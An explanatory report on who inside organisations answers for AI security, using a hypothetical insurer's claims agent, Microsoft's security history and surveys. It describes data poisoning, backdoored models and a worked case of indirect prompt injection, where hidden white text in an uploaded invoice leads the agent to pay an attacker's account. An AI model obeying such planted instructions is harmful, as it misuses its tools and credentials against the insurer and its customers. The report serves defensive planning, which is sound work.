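# Who is accountable for AI security inside organisations

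## The tasks of AI security and the people who could answer for them

AI security means protecting AI systems, and the data, models, tools and credentials they depend on, from attack and misuse. Using AI to defend other systems is a separate subject. AI governance is the broader oversight of all of an organisation's AI, and covers law, fairness, privacy and business risk as well as security.

People in several departments of a company do the work of AI security, and they report to different executives and earn promotions in different ways. After surveying more than 300 security professionals with Sounil Yu, Lenny Zeltser (2026) wrote in *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* that it is unsettled who must answer for a successful attack. Software companies had a similar argument before, when they adopted "shift left", which moved security work to earlier stages of development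 and so towards developers.

A hypothetical insurer wants to settle small claims faster. It licenses a large language model, a program that generates text, from a supplier, and its data scientists adapt the model on several years of past claims. Customers upload invoices, photographs and medical letters. The resulting claims assistant reads them, looks up the policy, drafts a decision and, if the claim is small enough, issues the payment. Because it can issue payments, the assistant is an AI agent, meaning an AI system that chooses its own steps and acts through tools and credentials.

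### What there is to protect

The insurer trains its model on past claims. An attacker who can add to or alter those claims can poison the model, making it give wrong answers either generally or only in response to a certain trigger phrase. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that poisoning a fairly small share of the data can be enough. It describes attackers buying some of the web domains that a public dataset draws from and replacing the pages. The method would be simpler at an insurer. A fraud ring whose padded claims were accepted for years has added false records to the training data, whether or not it meant to. Training data can also leak, because language models memorise some of it, and an attacker who already knows part of a record can often get the model to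 complete it.

A model may be compromised before the organisation acquires it. Someone can publish a model with a hidden backdoor, and Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which such backdoors survived both later adaptation by the user and additional safety training. A sound model is still open to theft, because carefully chosen queries can reveal parts of its internal design, and some inputs can fool it. In the classic demonstration, an image classifier reads a doctored stop sign as a speed limit sign. The insurer would worry more about a doctored photograph of a dented car. Attacks of this kind on data and models are called adversarial machine learning.

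The model also receives text while it runs. This includes the system prompt (the standing instructions that the insurer's developers wrote), what the customer types, and material that the application retrieves, such as the policy or an uploaded invoice. All of it arrives through the same channel, with no separate input for instructions and data. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this, because an attacker can put instructions where the data should be. They compare it to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

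Prompt injection is text in the input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker is the user. In the indirect form, the attacker plants the text in a document or web page that the application will later read, and the user is often the victim. Attackers also try to extract the system prompt, which would be useful to them if, for example, it contained the insurer's thresholds for suspecting fraud. In one set of tests that Vassilev and colleagues cite, a few fixed queries recovered more than 60 per cent of the prompts for some models.

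With tools and credentials, an assistant can act on its mistakes. Its tools are the policy database, the email system and the payment system, and an attacker who hijacks the assistant can use all of them. Its credentials are the keys and accounts it acts with. An attacker can steal these and use them directly, or trick the assistant into using them, which security engineers call a confused deputy attack. In Zeltser's survey, organisations were least likely to have dedicated controls for three things agents need to work: the software that connects the model to its tools, the text flowing through the agent, and the agent's credentials. Respondents most often named the text and the credentials as their biggest worry.

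Nobody can buy a model that resists all this. In March 2025 Vassilev and colleagues judged current models still highly vulnerable to direct prompt injection. They recommended, among other things, designing systems on the assumption that the model will produce malicious output if malicious people can reach it. If the model cannot guarantee a refusal, protection has to come from decisions about how much money the payment tool will release, which documents get through, and whether a person checks first. People who never work with the model make most of those decisions.

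### The functions and what drives them

Developers write the application around the model. They decide what text the model receives, which tools it can call and what happens to its output. Their managers mostly judge them on the features they deliver. The application security (AppSec) team, which tends to be small, reviews and tests what the developers build. It can often delay a release but does not write the product. It is judged on how many serious flaws it catches before launch, but it also draws complaints if it delays every launch.

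The data science team prepares the data and builds, trains or adapts models. At the insurer, the team might measure success by how often the assistant agrees with an experienced claims handler, which leaves out resistance to attack unless someone adds it.

The chief information security officer (CISO) leads security for the whole company and has a budget, a monitoring team and the authority to set security rules. A breach is the worst outcome for a CISO, so the job rewards caution. CISOs usually don't control which products the company launches. The governance, risk and compliance (GRC) function sets policy, keeps the record of risks and checks that people follow the rules. It aims for clean audits and satisfied regulators, and it can achieve both with a system that is well documented but easy to attack.

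The chief information officer runs the company's technology and answers for its cost and reliability. Some companies also have a chief AI officer, whose success depends on getting AI into use. The head of claims, who wanted the assistant, can set the payment limit or drop the project. The company judges the claims department on how quickly and cheaply it settles claims.

One person may fill several of these functions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, interviewed seven people involved with a public agency's AI tool for allocating housing assistance. Three of the seven were each a designer, developer and deployer.

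### Responsible and accountable

Managers distinguish between "responsible" and "accountable", though everyday English uses the two words interchangeably. A person is responsible for a task if they do it, and several people can be responsible for the same task. A person is accountable for it if they answer for the result and have the power to decide how the work is done. Ideally, each task has one named person who is accountable.

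Organisations usually record this in a RACI table, a type of project-management chart called a responsibility assignment matrix. The table lists tasks down the side and marks who is Responsible, Accountable, Consulted (asked before a decision) and Informed (told after it) for each one. Kim and colleagues use a RACI table to decide whom to question about each stage of an AI system's life, and their procedure starts by finding a named individual for every role.

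The case for a single name in the Accountable column is that when two people answer for a task, each can leave it to the other. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group whose contributors include Cisco, Meta, IBM and Anthropic, adopts this principle in its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), which calls for "exactly one accountable party" for each activity. But under the same framework, the agent platform provider and the application developer share accountability for what the most autonomous agents do.

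"Responsible" has other senses too, and people arguing about blame switch between them. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024), a paper on safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, distinguishes four: having duties that come with a role, having caused an outcome, being legally liable for it, and deserving moral blame or praise. One can apply without another, as when a company owes damages for something that none of its managers caused. The R in RACI refers to duties. The A matches none of the four exactly, because people assign it in advance. Without that assignment, blame may fall on whoever was nearest. Ryan and colleagues call a human operator who absorbs the blame for the outputs of someone else's system a "liability sink". At the insurer, that would be the claims handler on duty.

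Establishing an organisation's legal liability does little to identify who inside it is accountable. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares. No attacker was involved, but the accountability gap was of the same kind. According to CoSAI's *Who's Responsible When AI Goes Wrong?* (2026), nobody at the airline was clearly responsible for deciding what the chatbot could promise.

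Some risk always remains after everyone has done their work. A risk owner is the manager who may accept that risk on the organisation's behalf and who then answers for it. They need the authority to fund a fix or switch the system off, because without it they cannot meaningfully accept the consequences of keeping the system running.

Larger organisations, especially banks and insurers, also use the three lines model to divide these duties. The Institute of Internal Auditors issued the current version on 8 July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position* (2026), mainly for company boards. Management, the first line, "owns and manages risks" and runs the controls. Second-line roles, such as risk functions, supply expertise, monitoring and challenge. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance on both. Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) reports that the UK's financial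 regulator noted as early as 2003 that many firms worked this way.

GRC fits easily in the second line and the head of claims in the first, but security is harder to place. The governance writer Norman Marks points out in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines* that an information security team does first-line work when it designs and operates controls, and second-line work when it advises and challenges other people. The 2013 version of the model listed security as a second-line function, but the 2026 version gives no examples. Marks doubts that the model changes any board decisions. He recalls its developers telling him in 2013 that they meant it to explain internal audit, not to be a blueprint for companies to adopt. Many companies adopted it anyway, so a CISO today may both run a control and belong to the line that checks it.

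### Eight tasks

Securing the claims assistant consists of eight tasks. The insurer has identified who could do each one but has not yet named who is accountable for it.

| Task | What it means at the insurer | Who could do the work | Accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting training data | Checking past claims for fraud, tampering and personal details before adapting the model on them | Data science, GRC | |
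| Checking the model's origin | Confirming who made the model, that nobody has altered it, and what weaknesses the supplier admits | Data science, AppSec, GRC | |
| Limiting what the assistant may do | Setting payment ceilings, permitted payees and the reach of its credentials | Developers, CISO's team, head of claims | |
| Handling hostile input | Filtering uploads and keeping customers' text from working as instructions | Developers, data science | |
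| Testing by attack | Trying to break the assistant before launch and after each change | AppSec, data science, outside testers | |
| Monitoring | Logging what the assistant does with its tools and spotting what looks odd | CISO's team, developers, chief information officer's staff | |
| Responding to an incident | Stopping the assistant, recovering money, finding the cause | CISO's team, developers, claims staff | |
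| Accepting the remaining risk | Deciding, on the record, that the insurer can live with what is left | Head of claims, CISO, chief AI officer | |

In most rows, more than one person or team could plausibly do the task because it has a technical part and a business part. CoSAI describes a similar case, in which an agent negotiates supplier contracts for a financial firm. The application developer builds the guardrails that restrict what the agent can agree to, while the firm sets the rules behind them and decides when a human has to step in. A developer can enforce a £500 payment ceiling without knowing whether £500 is the right figure.

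### One attack, several missed chances

Suppose a customer uploads a garage's repair invoice as a PDF. A sentence hidden in white type on the white page states that the claim is approved and that payment should go at once to a certain account. The application extracts all the text in the file, including the hidden sentence, and adds it to the model's input below the system prompt. The model follows the sentence as an instruction and calls the payment tool. The payment system finds the assistant's credential valid and pays.

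The developers could have discarded invisible text, or built the payment tool to refuse any account not on the customer's policy, but they thought it was up to the supplier, or at least the data scientists, to make the model resist such tricks. The data scientists could have tested the adapted model on invoices containing hidden instructions, but their target was accuracy and they thought security testing was AppSec's job. AppSec tested the application for the flaws it knew from web software, and left the model's behaviour to the people who understood models. The CISO's team could have given the assistant a narrower credential or set an alert for first-time payees, but a payment from an authorised system looked to them like a claims matter. The head of claims could have had a person approve each new payee, but assumed that security had cleared the product. GRC had entered the assistant in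 its risk register, but listed the owner as "AI programme" rather than a person.

None of these people acted unreasonably. Ryan and colleagues draw on earlier work that sorts failures of responsibility into types, including duties that nobody assigned, duties that two parties hold, and duties that nobody communicated. The insurer has at least two of these failures: nobody had the job of checking for hidden text, and nobody told the head of claims what AppSec's tests had left out. The political theorist Dennis Thompson calls the general difficulty the problem of many hands: so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is responsible for it.

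The same thing happens between companies. CoSAI describes a prompt injection that gets a customer-service chatbot to expose personal data. Typically, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames its customer, and the application team blames the model's limitations. In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), researchers who reported flaws of this sort to AI vendors recount that almost every vendor called prompt injection "out of scope" for its security programme.

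CoSAI proposes dividing responsibility for the failure among four parties. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, the cloud provider for isolating one customer's systems from another's, the application developer for input checks and access to data, and the deploying organisation for deciding what data the chatbot could reach. CoSAI also assigns each kind of prompt to an owner, but the insurer's invoice is hard to classify. On a rented AI platform, the platform's customer, here the insurer, is responsible for what a user submits, while the customer and provider share responsibility for retrieved documents. An uploaded PDF that the assistant opens later could fall into either category.

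The insurer also built the application, so it counts as two of CoSAI's four parties. Within that company, CoSAI suggests a committee with a lead for each layer of the system and an executive sponsor who is accountable, but it does not specify which executive.

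## How developers came to share responsibility for software security

For a long time, developers wrote software and a separate security team tested it shortly before release. *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and Babar, 2022) describes that testing as a slow quality check at the end of the process. This division made it clear who was responsible for security, but there were never many specialists, and they saw the code only when it was nearly finished and design flaws were hard to fix.

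Microsoft left the fullest record of a company moving away from this arrangement. Steve Lipner of Microsoft told DevX that in early 2000 the company set up a team, the Secure Windows Initiative, to train product teams and help them review their designs and code. Michael Howard, who worked on that team, recalls in Microsoft's 2022 retrospective that the approach went well but "simply wasn't scalable". Product teams kept asking the same questions about code, so he and a colleague, David LeBlanc, wrote a book of answers to free themselves for harder problems.

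### Code Red and the halt of 2002

In July 2001 Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another), spread through Microsoft's web server software. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, trace it to an error in a single line of code. The error allowed a buffer overflow, in which the server software accepted more data than it had set aside memory for and the excess overwrote neighbouring memory, where an attacker could place instructions. The faulty code ran by default, so a server could be infected even if its owner had done nothing unwise.

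A second worm, Nimda, followed the same year, and Howard recalls that some customers began to rethink their use of the product. Attacks also took developers away from their work. Route Fifty's *When software development produces a lemon, make lemonade* (2014) reports that Microsoft at one point bussed engineers, many of them busy with the next version of Windows, to a call centre to help customers clean their machines. Developers are best placed to avoid one-line errors in the code they write, and Microsoft's managers began to act on that.

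They first tried it on .NET, Microsoft's platform for building applications, which was a fairly small product. In October 2001 the .NET security team showed Howard some flaws it had found. The company paused development, trained everyone who worked on .NET and had them look for more flaws. In January 2002 Bill Gates sent all employees a memo that put security at the centre of what he called Trustworthy Computing, and the Windows division paused development next. SecurityWeek quotes Glenn Pittaway, a senior director of software security at Microsoft, who remembered that pausing Windows seemed ridiculous at first, because .NET had a few hundred developers and Windows had 9,000 people.

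Accounts differ on how much work Microsoft stopped and for how long. Kumar and colleagues, writing 18 years later, say Microsoft halted work on all new software for two months. Route Fifty reports that Microsoft's head of corporate privacy announced one month without new code on 1 February 2002. *Security Coding Halt, New Hires* (Cherry, 2002), an analyst's report from the same month, describes a one-month suspension of work on the next Windows server. The accounts from the time are probably the better guide to what Microsoft planned, though the halt may have lasted longer than intended.

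During the halt, security experts worked beside developers. Testers, program managers and documentation writers also took the training. Then the product teams reviewed their own code, a task previously done mostly by specialists.

### The Security Development Lifecycle

The halt squeezed a lot of work that belonged at different stages of a product's development into a few weeks. Microsoft spread that work out again in a process called the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), which became company policy in 2004. The SDL covered any software that handled personal data, ran in an organisation or connected to a network. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) set out who did what.

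At the start of a project, the product team asked the central security team for an adviser, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". While designing the product, the team did threat modelling, which meant listing for each component what an attacker might want, how an attacker could reach it, how likely the harm was and what would prevent it. Developers then wrote code to common standards, ran tools that scan source code for typical errors, and reviewed one another's work. They also used fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it breaks. Once the product was functionally complete, the team reviewed and tested the code again, this time including old code that nobody had touched.

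The central team returned for a Final Security Review two to six months before the software was complete. Reviewers interviewed the product team and looked again at bugs that developers had dismissed as harmless. For major releases they also did penetration testing, in which specialists attack a product to find its weaknesses. Lipner and Howard saw the review as a way to give the product team and top management a picture of how well the software would withstand attack, rather than as a simple pass or fail. If the penetration testers found many flaws, the right response was to go back and fix whichever earlier step had let them through.

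In RACI terms, developers became responsible for most security tasks, while the central team was responsible for training, advice and the final check. Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small so that responsibility, and the resources to meet it, stayed with the product teams. Advisers helped teams solve their problems themselves.

*Simplified Implementation of the Microsoft SDL* (Microsoft, 2010), a guide for other companies, still gives advisers from outside a project the authority to reject its security plans. It also describes the security champion, a member of the project team who tracks security issues and reports on them to the adviser. Microsoft adds that the champion "does not have sole responsibility" for making sure that a release has dealt with all the security issues.

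### What Microsoft's figures can show

After Microsoft introduced the SDL, according to Kumar and colleagues, reported vulnerabilities fell by 45 per cent from Windows XP to Windows Vista, and by 91 per cent from SQL Server 2000 to SQL Server 2005, two versions of Microsoft's database. All the authors worked at Microsoft, and the figures also seem to come from the company.

The 45 per cent comes from a report by Jeff Jones, a security strategy director at Microsoft. According to a summary on a Microsoft blog, *Vista Vulnerability report published for Year 1*, the company fixed 36 vulnerabilities in Vista's first year, compared with 65 in XP's. Wilson's *Windows Vista Security One Year Later*, another Microsoft post about the report, gives 68 for XP. The source of the 91 per cent is less clear. Kumar and colleagues cite one shortened web link for both figures, and a Microsoft blog post on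 the SDL and SQL Server refers readers to an analysis by "Jeff", presumably Jones.

Readers objected that it was unfair to compare Vista with the XP of 2001. Most XP users had since moved to Service Pack 2, a 2004 update with much better security. Computerworld's *Microsoft ballyhoos Vista's lower patch count* reported that the gap shrank when Jones repeated the comparison for the calendar year 2007.

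| What Microsoft counted | Windows XP | Windows Vista | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws fixed in the first year on sale, Microsoft summary | 65 | 36 | 45% fewer |
| The same, as given by Wilson | 68 | 36 | 47% fewer |
| Flaws fixed during 2007, XP with Service Pack 2 | 56 | 45 | 20% fewer |
| Of those, flaws rated critical or important | 50 | 36 | 28% fewer |

Both comparisons have flaws. Vista's first year came about five years after XP's, and companies were slow to switch to Vista, which may have made it a less interesting target. The 20 per cent figure for Vista against Service Pack 2, by contrast, probably understates the progress since 2001, because Microsoft had already done a good deal of security work on that update. In *Building Security into Windows Vista and the Microsoft Culture*, Howard wrote that Vista was on track to have about half as many vulnerabilities as Service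 Pack 2, but Jones's count for 2007 does not support this.

Vulnerability counts also include only the flaws people have found. Jones accepted that they cannot measure how secure a system is in absolute terms. John Pescatore of the research firm Gartner told Computerworld, for its report on the first-year figures, that it mattered more what attackers were targeting and how painful the patches were to install. He still called Vista a definite improvement.

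Some evidence on the database comes from outside Microsoft. The security researcher David Litchfield compared SQL Server with Oracle's product and credited the SDL with Microsoft's low flaw count since 2002, because Microsoft fed the lessons of each mistake back into the process. As far as he could tell, Oracle kept making the same basic errors. Microsoft's *Benefits of the Security Development Life Cycle* (2006) reports his work, but the judgement is his, and a comparison with a competitor over the same years is stronger evidence than a vendor's before-and-after count. The formal SDL began after 2002, so some of the credit must belong to the emergency work that preceded it.

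Microsoft's software very likely did get harder to attack, even if the exact percentages mean little. They are weaker evidence about who should be accountable. While developers took on new duties, Microsoft was also building better scanning tools, adding defences to its compiler, switching off features by default and having a central team check each release before it shipped. A count of patches can't show how much each change contributed. Lipner and Howard wrote in 2005 that it was still "premature" to make conclusive claims about even the SDL as a whole.

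### The arrangement that spread

Other large companies adopted a similar arrangement. A central software security group, often the AppSec team under another name, sets the rules and handles difficult cases. Security champions sit in the development teams. Automated checks run in the build pipeline, the series of steps that turns a developer's change into released software. When a developer submits a change, a scanner looks for known kinds of flaw and may block the release if it finds a serious one. The developer fixes it, perhaps with the champion's help, and asks the central group if neither knows what to do. Microsoft has adapted its own process in this direction because companies now ship software faster and more often (Microsoft, 2024).

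The main source on how common these practices are is the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), an ongoing study that began with nine companies in 2008. Assessors interview about 20 people at each company and record which of about 120 security activities the company carries out. The latest edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), covers 111 organisations, which together have about 223,700 developers and 91,200 applications, according to CIO Influence.

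An earlier edition, Black Duck's *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), covered 130 companies with roughly 270,000 developers. The companies had about 3,600 people in central security groups, or one for every 75 developers, and about 7,500 security champions, or one for every 36. About 86 per cent of the companies used automated code review tools, and 91 per cent had security checkpoints in their development process.

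The BSIMM is a good record of what fairly committed companies do, but the companies in it are not typical. A company must have a central security group to take part, so the BSIMM cannot be used to estimate how many companies have one. Its publisher, Black Duck, also sells software security products.

Security champions were concentrated in a minority of companies. Weir, Migues and Williams, in *Exploring the Shift in Security Responsibility*, analysed BSIMM records on 211 companies over the 12 years to 2020. The median company had 800 developers, a central security group of six and no champions, while the top tenth had 78 or more champions. Quite a few companies started a champions programme and then dropped it, although the numbers were growing towards the end of the period.

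Synopsys' *BSIMM trends and recommendations* reports that companies with security champions scored 25 per cent higher in 2023 than those without. This is weaker evidence for champions than it sounds, because a BSIMM score reflects the security activities a company performs rather than the attacks it avoids, and creating a group of champions has itself been one of those activities. Companies that take security seriously may also be more likely both to have champions and to perform the other activities.

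Weir and colleagues found that, in the last five years or so of the records, developers did more security work, but central groups also did more for developers, and the central groups' work for management grew faster still. They had expected central groups to do less for developers as developers took over the work. The result is rough, because they had to decide for themselves which activities belonged to whom, and they counted activities rather than hours. It still counts against the idea that a company can hand security to its developers and then shrink the security team.

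### Duties without time, training or authority

Shift left is usually part of DevSecOps, an approach in which development, security and operations staff work together on software they release continuously. When a company releases every day, a security team cannot hold each version back for a long test at the end, so developers test for security while they write the code.

Rajapakse and colleagues studied 48 recorded webinars, talks and panel discussions in which practitioners described sharing responsibility for software security. They found that roles and ownership were often unclear. In one workflow they describe, a developer has the task of scanning the code but lacks the expertise to interpret the results, and has to go back to the security team several times, first to separate real flaws from false alarms and later to get the fix approved for release.

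Developers often lack security training too. In *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 practitioners about code review, in which developers check each other's changes. Of those surveyed, 126 worked for companies or projects that expected developers to ensure security. About two thirds reported that their company provided no security training, and 122 got no acknowledgement for reviewing code securely. Before mentioning security, the researchers asked what participants looked for in a review, and nine people brought it up. Afterwards, 111 claimed always to consider it.

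People don't report their own habits very reliably, as that last pair of numbers illustrates, but respondents had less reason to misreport whether their employer trained them. Training was more common at the BSIMM companies. Weir and colleagues found that 61 per cent of them provided general security awareness training between 2015 and 2020, though only 26 per cent had advanced courses for particular roles.

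Developers spend 15 per cent of their engineering time sorting through security alerts, according to *State of AI in Security & Development* (2026), a survey of 450 security leaders, developers and AppSec engineers in Europe and the United States. Two thirds of respondents admitted to bypassing security, dismissing findings or delaying fixes because of false alarms. Aikido, which ran the survey, sells security tools to developers and so has an interest in the results.

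In 2002, Microsoft gave its developers a month to work on security, a course and an expert to ask. Many of the companies that later shifted left seem to have given developers the new duties without that support. The complaint is a fair criticism of how companies did it, but it doesn't show whether developers with proper support are able and willing to write secure code.

### Down to the platform or up to the leadership

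One reply, which Richard Seroter of Google Cloud argued for in 2023, is to "shift down" by building security into the platform that developers work on, so that they get it without having to think about it. If every application logs its users in through the same well-tested component, application developers don't have to know how to write a secure login. Microsoft had done some of this early on. Lee Holmes, a security architect there, recalls in the company's retrospective that developers could protect their programs from entire classes of attack by setting a few compiler switches.

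A small platform team is then accountable for the defaults, and developers are accountable mainly for departing from them. This arrangement suits a company with few specialists, but only about a quarter of the companies that Weir and colleagues studied had built secure-by-design frameworks or libraries of this kind. Someone else must still make business decisions, such as setting the insurer's payment ceiling.

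In April 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several other countries began a campaign called "secure by design", a phrase that Lipner and Howard had already used for one of Microsoft's principles in 2005. The campaign asks software companies to take ownership of their customers' security, to be open about flaws, and to have senior executives lead the effort. In May 2024, 68 companies signed a voluntary, legally non-binding pledge to make measurable progress within a year on goals such as getting rid of default passwords.

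The case for starting with executives is that they set the deadlines and the budget. A developer whose manager wants the product on Friday cannot give herself another week to fix it. Lipner and Howard thought Microsoft's 2002 effort would have been much more difficult without active support from top management, and Howard later wrote that big changes in a large software company happen only "when the boss says you have to do so". But an executive who accepts the duty still has to assign the tasks to somebody. CISA also addresses software makers, so it is less help to a company like the insurer, which builds an application for its own use on somebody else's model.

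### Code written by AI

All these arrangements assume that a developer wrote the code, or at least understands it. That assumption is no longer safe with AI coding tools, and the BSIMM companies have started to adjust. BriefGlance's *AI and Regulations Redefine Application Security Priorities in BSIMM16 Report* notes a 12 per cent increase in ranking AI-generated code by risk and a 10 per cent increase in custom rules for automated code review.

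Suppose one of the insurer's developers asks a coding tool to write a function that reads uploaded invoices. She skims the code and adds it to the product. The tool cannot be accountable, because it has no authority over the product and cannot answer for it. The developer is responsible for the code she accepted, much as she would be for a colleague's code she had approved. Whoever was already accountable for the product remains accountable.

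That rule works only as long as people can review what they accept. Saumitra Das of Qualys told ReversingLabs that organisations are receiving large amounts of AI-generated code and lack people who can really understand it. He suggests using other AI models to review it. Dag Flachet of Codific expects fewer plain coding mistakes and more flaws in architecture and business logic, which scanners are bad at catching. Both work for security companies, but if Flachet is right, automated checks may not be able to replace human reviewers.

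Jason Soroko of Sectigo suggests treating AI output like third-party software and putting it through the same controls. The comparison fits accountability quite well, because a company that builds somebody else's library into its product already has to answer to customers for what the library does. One difference is that a library usually has a maintainer who publishes fixes, whereas a company that accepts generated code has to fix it itself.

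Staff who are not engineers can now produce software too. If a claims handler gets a chatbot to write a small program that sorts incoming claims, the program may never pass through a build pipeline, and AppSec may not know it exists. The SDL gave its duties to a product team, but this program does not have one. The claims handler cannot reasonably be held accountable for flaws she has no means of recognising. Her manager is a better candidate, because the manager can at least decide whether such a program may touch customers' data and, if so, send it to the engineers.

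In Aikido's survey, one in five respondents reported a serious incident linked to AI code. "Linked to" is a broad term, and without a matching figure for code written by people, the result cannot show that AI code is more dangerous. Aikido also asked who would ultimately be held accountable if a vulnerability from AI-generated code later caused an incident, and 53 per cent said the security team.

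In Aikido's survey, 53 per cent of respondents expected the security team to be blamed for such incidents, even though the team did not write the code and may never have seen it. Aikido's headline says that these respondents blame the security team, but the question asked who would be blamed in a hypothetical case, not who deserved it. Respondents could choose several answers, so many of them may also have named the developers. Andy Boura, the CISO of Rothesay, says in the report that respondents are clearly unsure where accountability should sit. While 96 per cent think AI will eventually write secure and reliable code, only 21 per cent think it will do so without human oversight.

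## Who is in charge of AI security now, according to surveys

Aikido asked only about flaws in AI-generated code. Other organisations have asked who is in charge of AI security, or of AI more generally, and their results vary widely. The share of respondents who gave the CISO or the security team a leading role ranges from 7 to 96 per cent.

Two of the surveys date from the second half of 2025. Google paid for one and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes good practice in cloud security, reported the results in a press release, *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025). Acuvity, which sells AI security software, ran the other survey, and Proofpoint, another security vendor, now publishes the results in *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025). Earlier in 2025, the testing company Mindgard surveyed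 visitors to two security conferences, according to CIO Influence's *Shadow AI Pervasive, Including in Cybersecurity Teams, Mindgard Survey Warns*.

Three more surveys followed in 2026. ISACA (2026), a professional association, polled people who work in IT audit, governance, security and privacy. Zeltser and Yu published their survey in September. IANS, which sells security research, and Artico Search, which recruits executives, published theirs in October. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) breaks down the IANS and Artico results by company size.

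| Survey | Date | Run or paid for by | Who answered | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIO Influence | 2025 | Mindgard | Over 500 security professionals | Who is responsible for managing AI risk | No designated owner 39%, security team 38%, data science 17%, executives 16%, legal or compliance 15% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Summer 2025 | Cloud Security Alliance, Google | 300 IT and security professionals in several regions | Which team leads the protection of AI | Security team 53% |
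| Proofpoint | August to September 2025 | Acuvity | 275 senior people at US companies | "Who has primary responsibility for AI security in your organization?" | CIO or IT 29%, chief data officer 17.4%, infrastructure or operations 15%, CISO or security 14.5%, chief technology officer or engineering 12.3%, shared 10.1% |
| ISACA | 2026 | ISACA | Over 3,400 audit, governance, security and privacy staff | Who has ultimate responsibility for harm from AI | Board or executives 28%, CIO or chief technology officer 18%, CISO 13%, do not know 20% |
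| Zeltser | September 2026 | Zeltser and Yu | Over 300 security professionals | Who is primarily accountable for AI security decisions | CISO or central security leadership, under half; shared with no primary owner, one in eight; not established, one in eight |
| Hinton | October 2026 | IANS, Artico Search | 514 CISOs | Which executive has primary accountability for AI governance | Revenue under $1 billion: CISO 26%, CIO 20%. $1 billion to $10 billion: CIO 38%, CISO 11%. $10 billion or more: chief AI officer 22%, CIO 18%, CISO 7% |

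### Securing AI, governing it and answering for harm

The surveys' results differ partly because their questions differ. At the insurer, keeping hidden instructions out of the claims assistant is a security matter, and most staff would refer a reporter's questions about it to the CISO. Whether the assistant may read medical letters and whether it treats customers fairly are governance matters, which the chief AI officer might decide. If the assistant pays a fraud ring two million pounds, the regulator will want to hear from the chief executive. One employee could truthfully name any of the three, depending on the question, so ISACA's 13 per cent for the CISO and the Cloud Security Alliance's 53 per cent for the security team do not contradict each other.

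A more loosely worded question can also raise the CISO's share. Splunk's *How CISOs Build Lasting Resilience in the AI Era* reports that 96 per cent of 650 surveyed CISOs are responsible for AI governance and risk management. IANS also put its question about AI governance only to CISOs, but it asked which one executive had primary accountability, and the CISO's share never exceeded 26 per cent. Splunk's survey could count a CISO as responsible even if they only vet models or comment on the policy.

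A third survey, by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, falls between these two. It found that 76 per cent of security teams had some role in governing their organisation's AI, up from 68 per cent a year earlier (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). Their most common task was assessing and attacking AI systems to find weaknesses, followed by helping IT and data teams deploy AI securely, and then writing policy. Security teams can do all of this without making the final decisions, and one respondent described the job as "Draft governance and provide advice for leadership to ignore".

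### The people who answered

Differences in question wording do not explain every gap in the table. The Cloud Security Alliance and Acuvity both asked who protects AI, within a few months of each other and with samples of similar size. In one survey 53 per cent of respondents named the security team, and in the other 14.5 per cent did.

The survey results probably differ because the respondents held different jobs. Hillary Baron of the Cloud Security Alliance says in Techstrong TV's *AI Security* that its respondents came mainly from the organisation's audience. About 20 per cent were top executives and 15 per cent directors, while the largest group, about a third, were managers and staff. Acuvity surveyed vice-presidents and directors in security, IT, risk and compliance, along with CIOs, CISOs and chief data officers. People know their own department's work best and may be inclined to name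 it, which would favour the security team in a sample with many security engineers and the CIO in a sample with many CIOs.

The CIO's lead may also have other causes. The Daily Upside's *CIOs Outrank CISOs as AI Security Leaders* attributes it to CIOs usually overseeing the first adoption of a new technology, which leaves them to handle its safety problems too. Some security teams are also part of the IT department, so respondents there could reasonably name either the CIO or the CISO. Acuvity could test these explanations by publishing the answers by job title. If CISOs also named the CIO, loyalty to one's own department would not explain the lead.

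Proofpoint emphasises the CISO's fourth place. The CISO is about eight people out of 275 behind the chief data officer, who is second, and another sample could easily have reversed their order. The CIO's lead over the CISO, about 40 people, is too large to be explained by chance. The report also needs careful reading because it labels a question about likely incidents "select one only", although the answers add up to about 300 per cent. The answers about responsibility add up to 98 per cent, which is consistent with each person choosing one.

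Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence* reports that over half of respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance's survey named security teams as the main owners of AI protection. Responsibility for deploying AI was spread across AI teams, IT departments and mixed groups. If that is typical, many security teams are protecting systems that somebody else decided to launch.

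### How company size changes the answer

IANS has the most useful data because its figures separate companies by revenue. The CISO was accountable for AI governance at 26 per cent of companies with revenue under $1 billion (249 CISOs answered), 11 per cent of those with $1 billion to $10 billion (192 answered), and 7 per cent of those above $10 billion (73 answered).

A combined figure for all three groups depends heavily on the mix of company sizes in the sample. The percentages correspond to about 65, 21 and 5 companies, or 91 out of 514, which is about 18 per cent. If IANS had surveyed equal numbers in each group and received the same answers, the total would have been about 15 per cent. If nine in ten of the companies had been small, with the rest split evenly, it would have been about 24 per cent. The total could therefore change from one year to the next because the sample changed,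 even if no company had.

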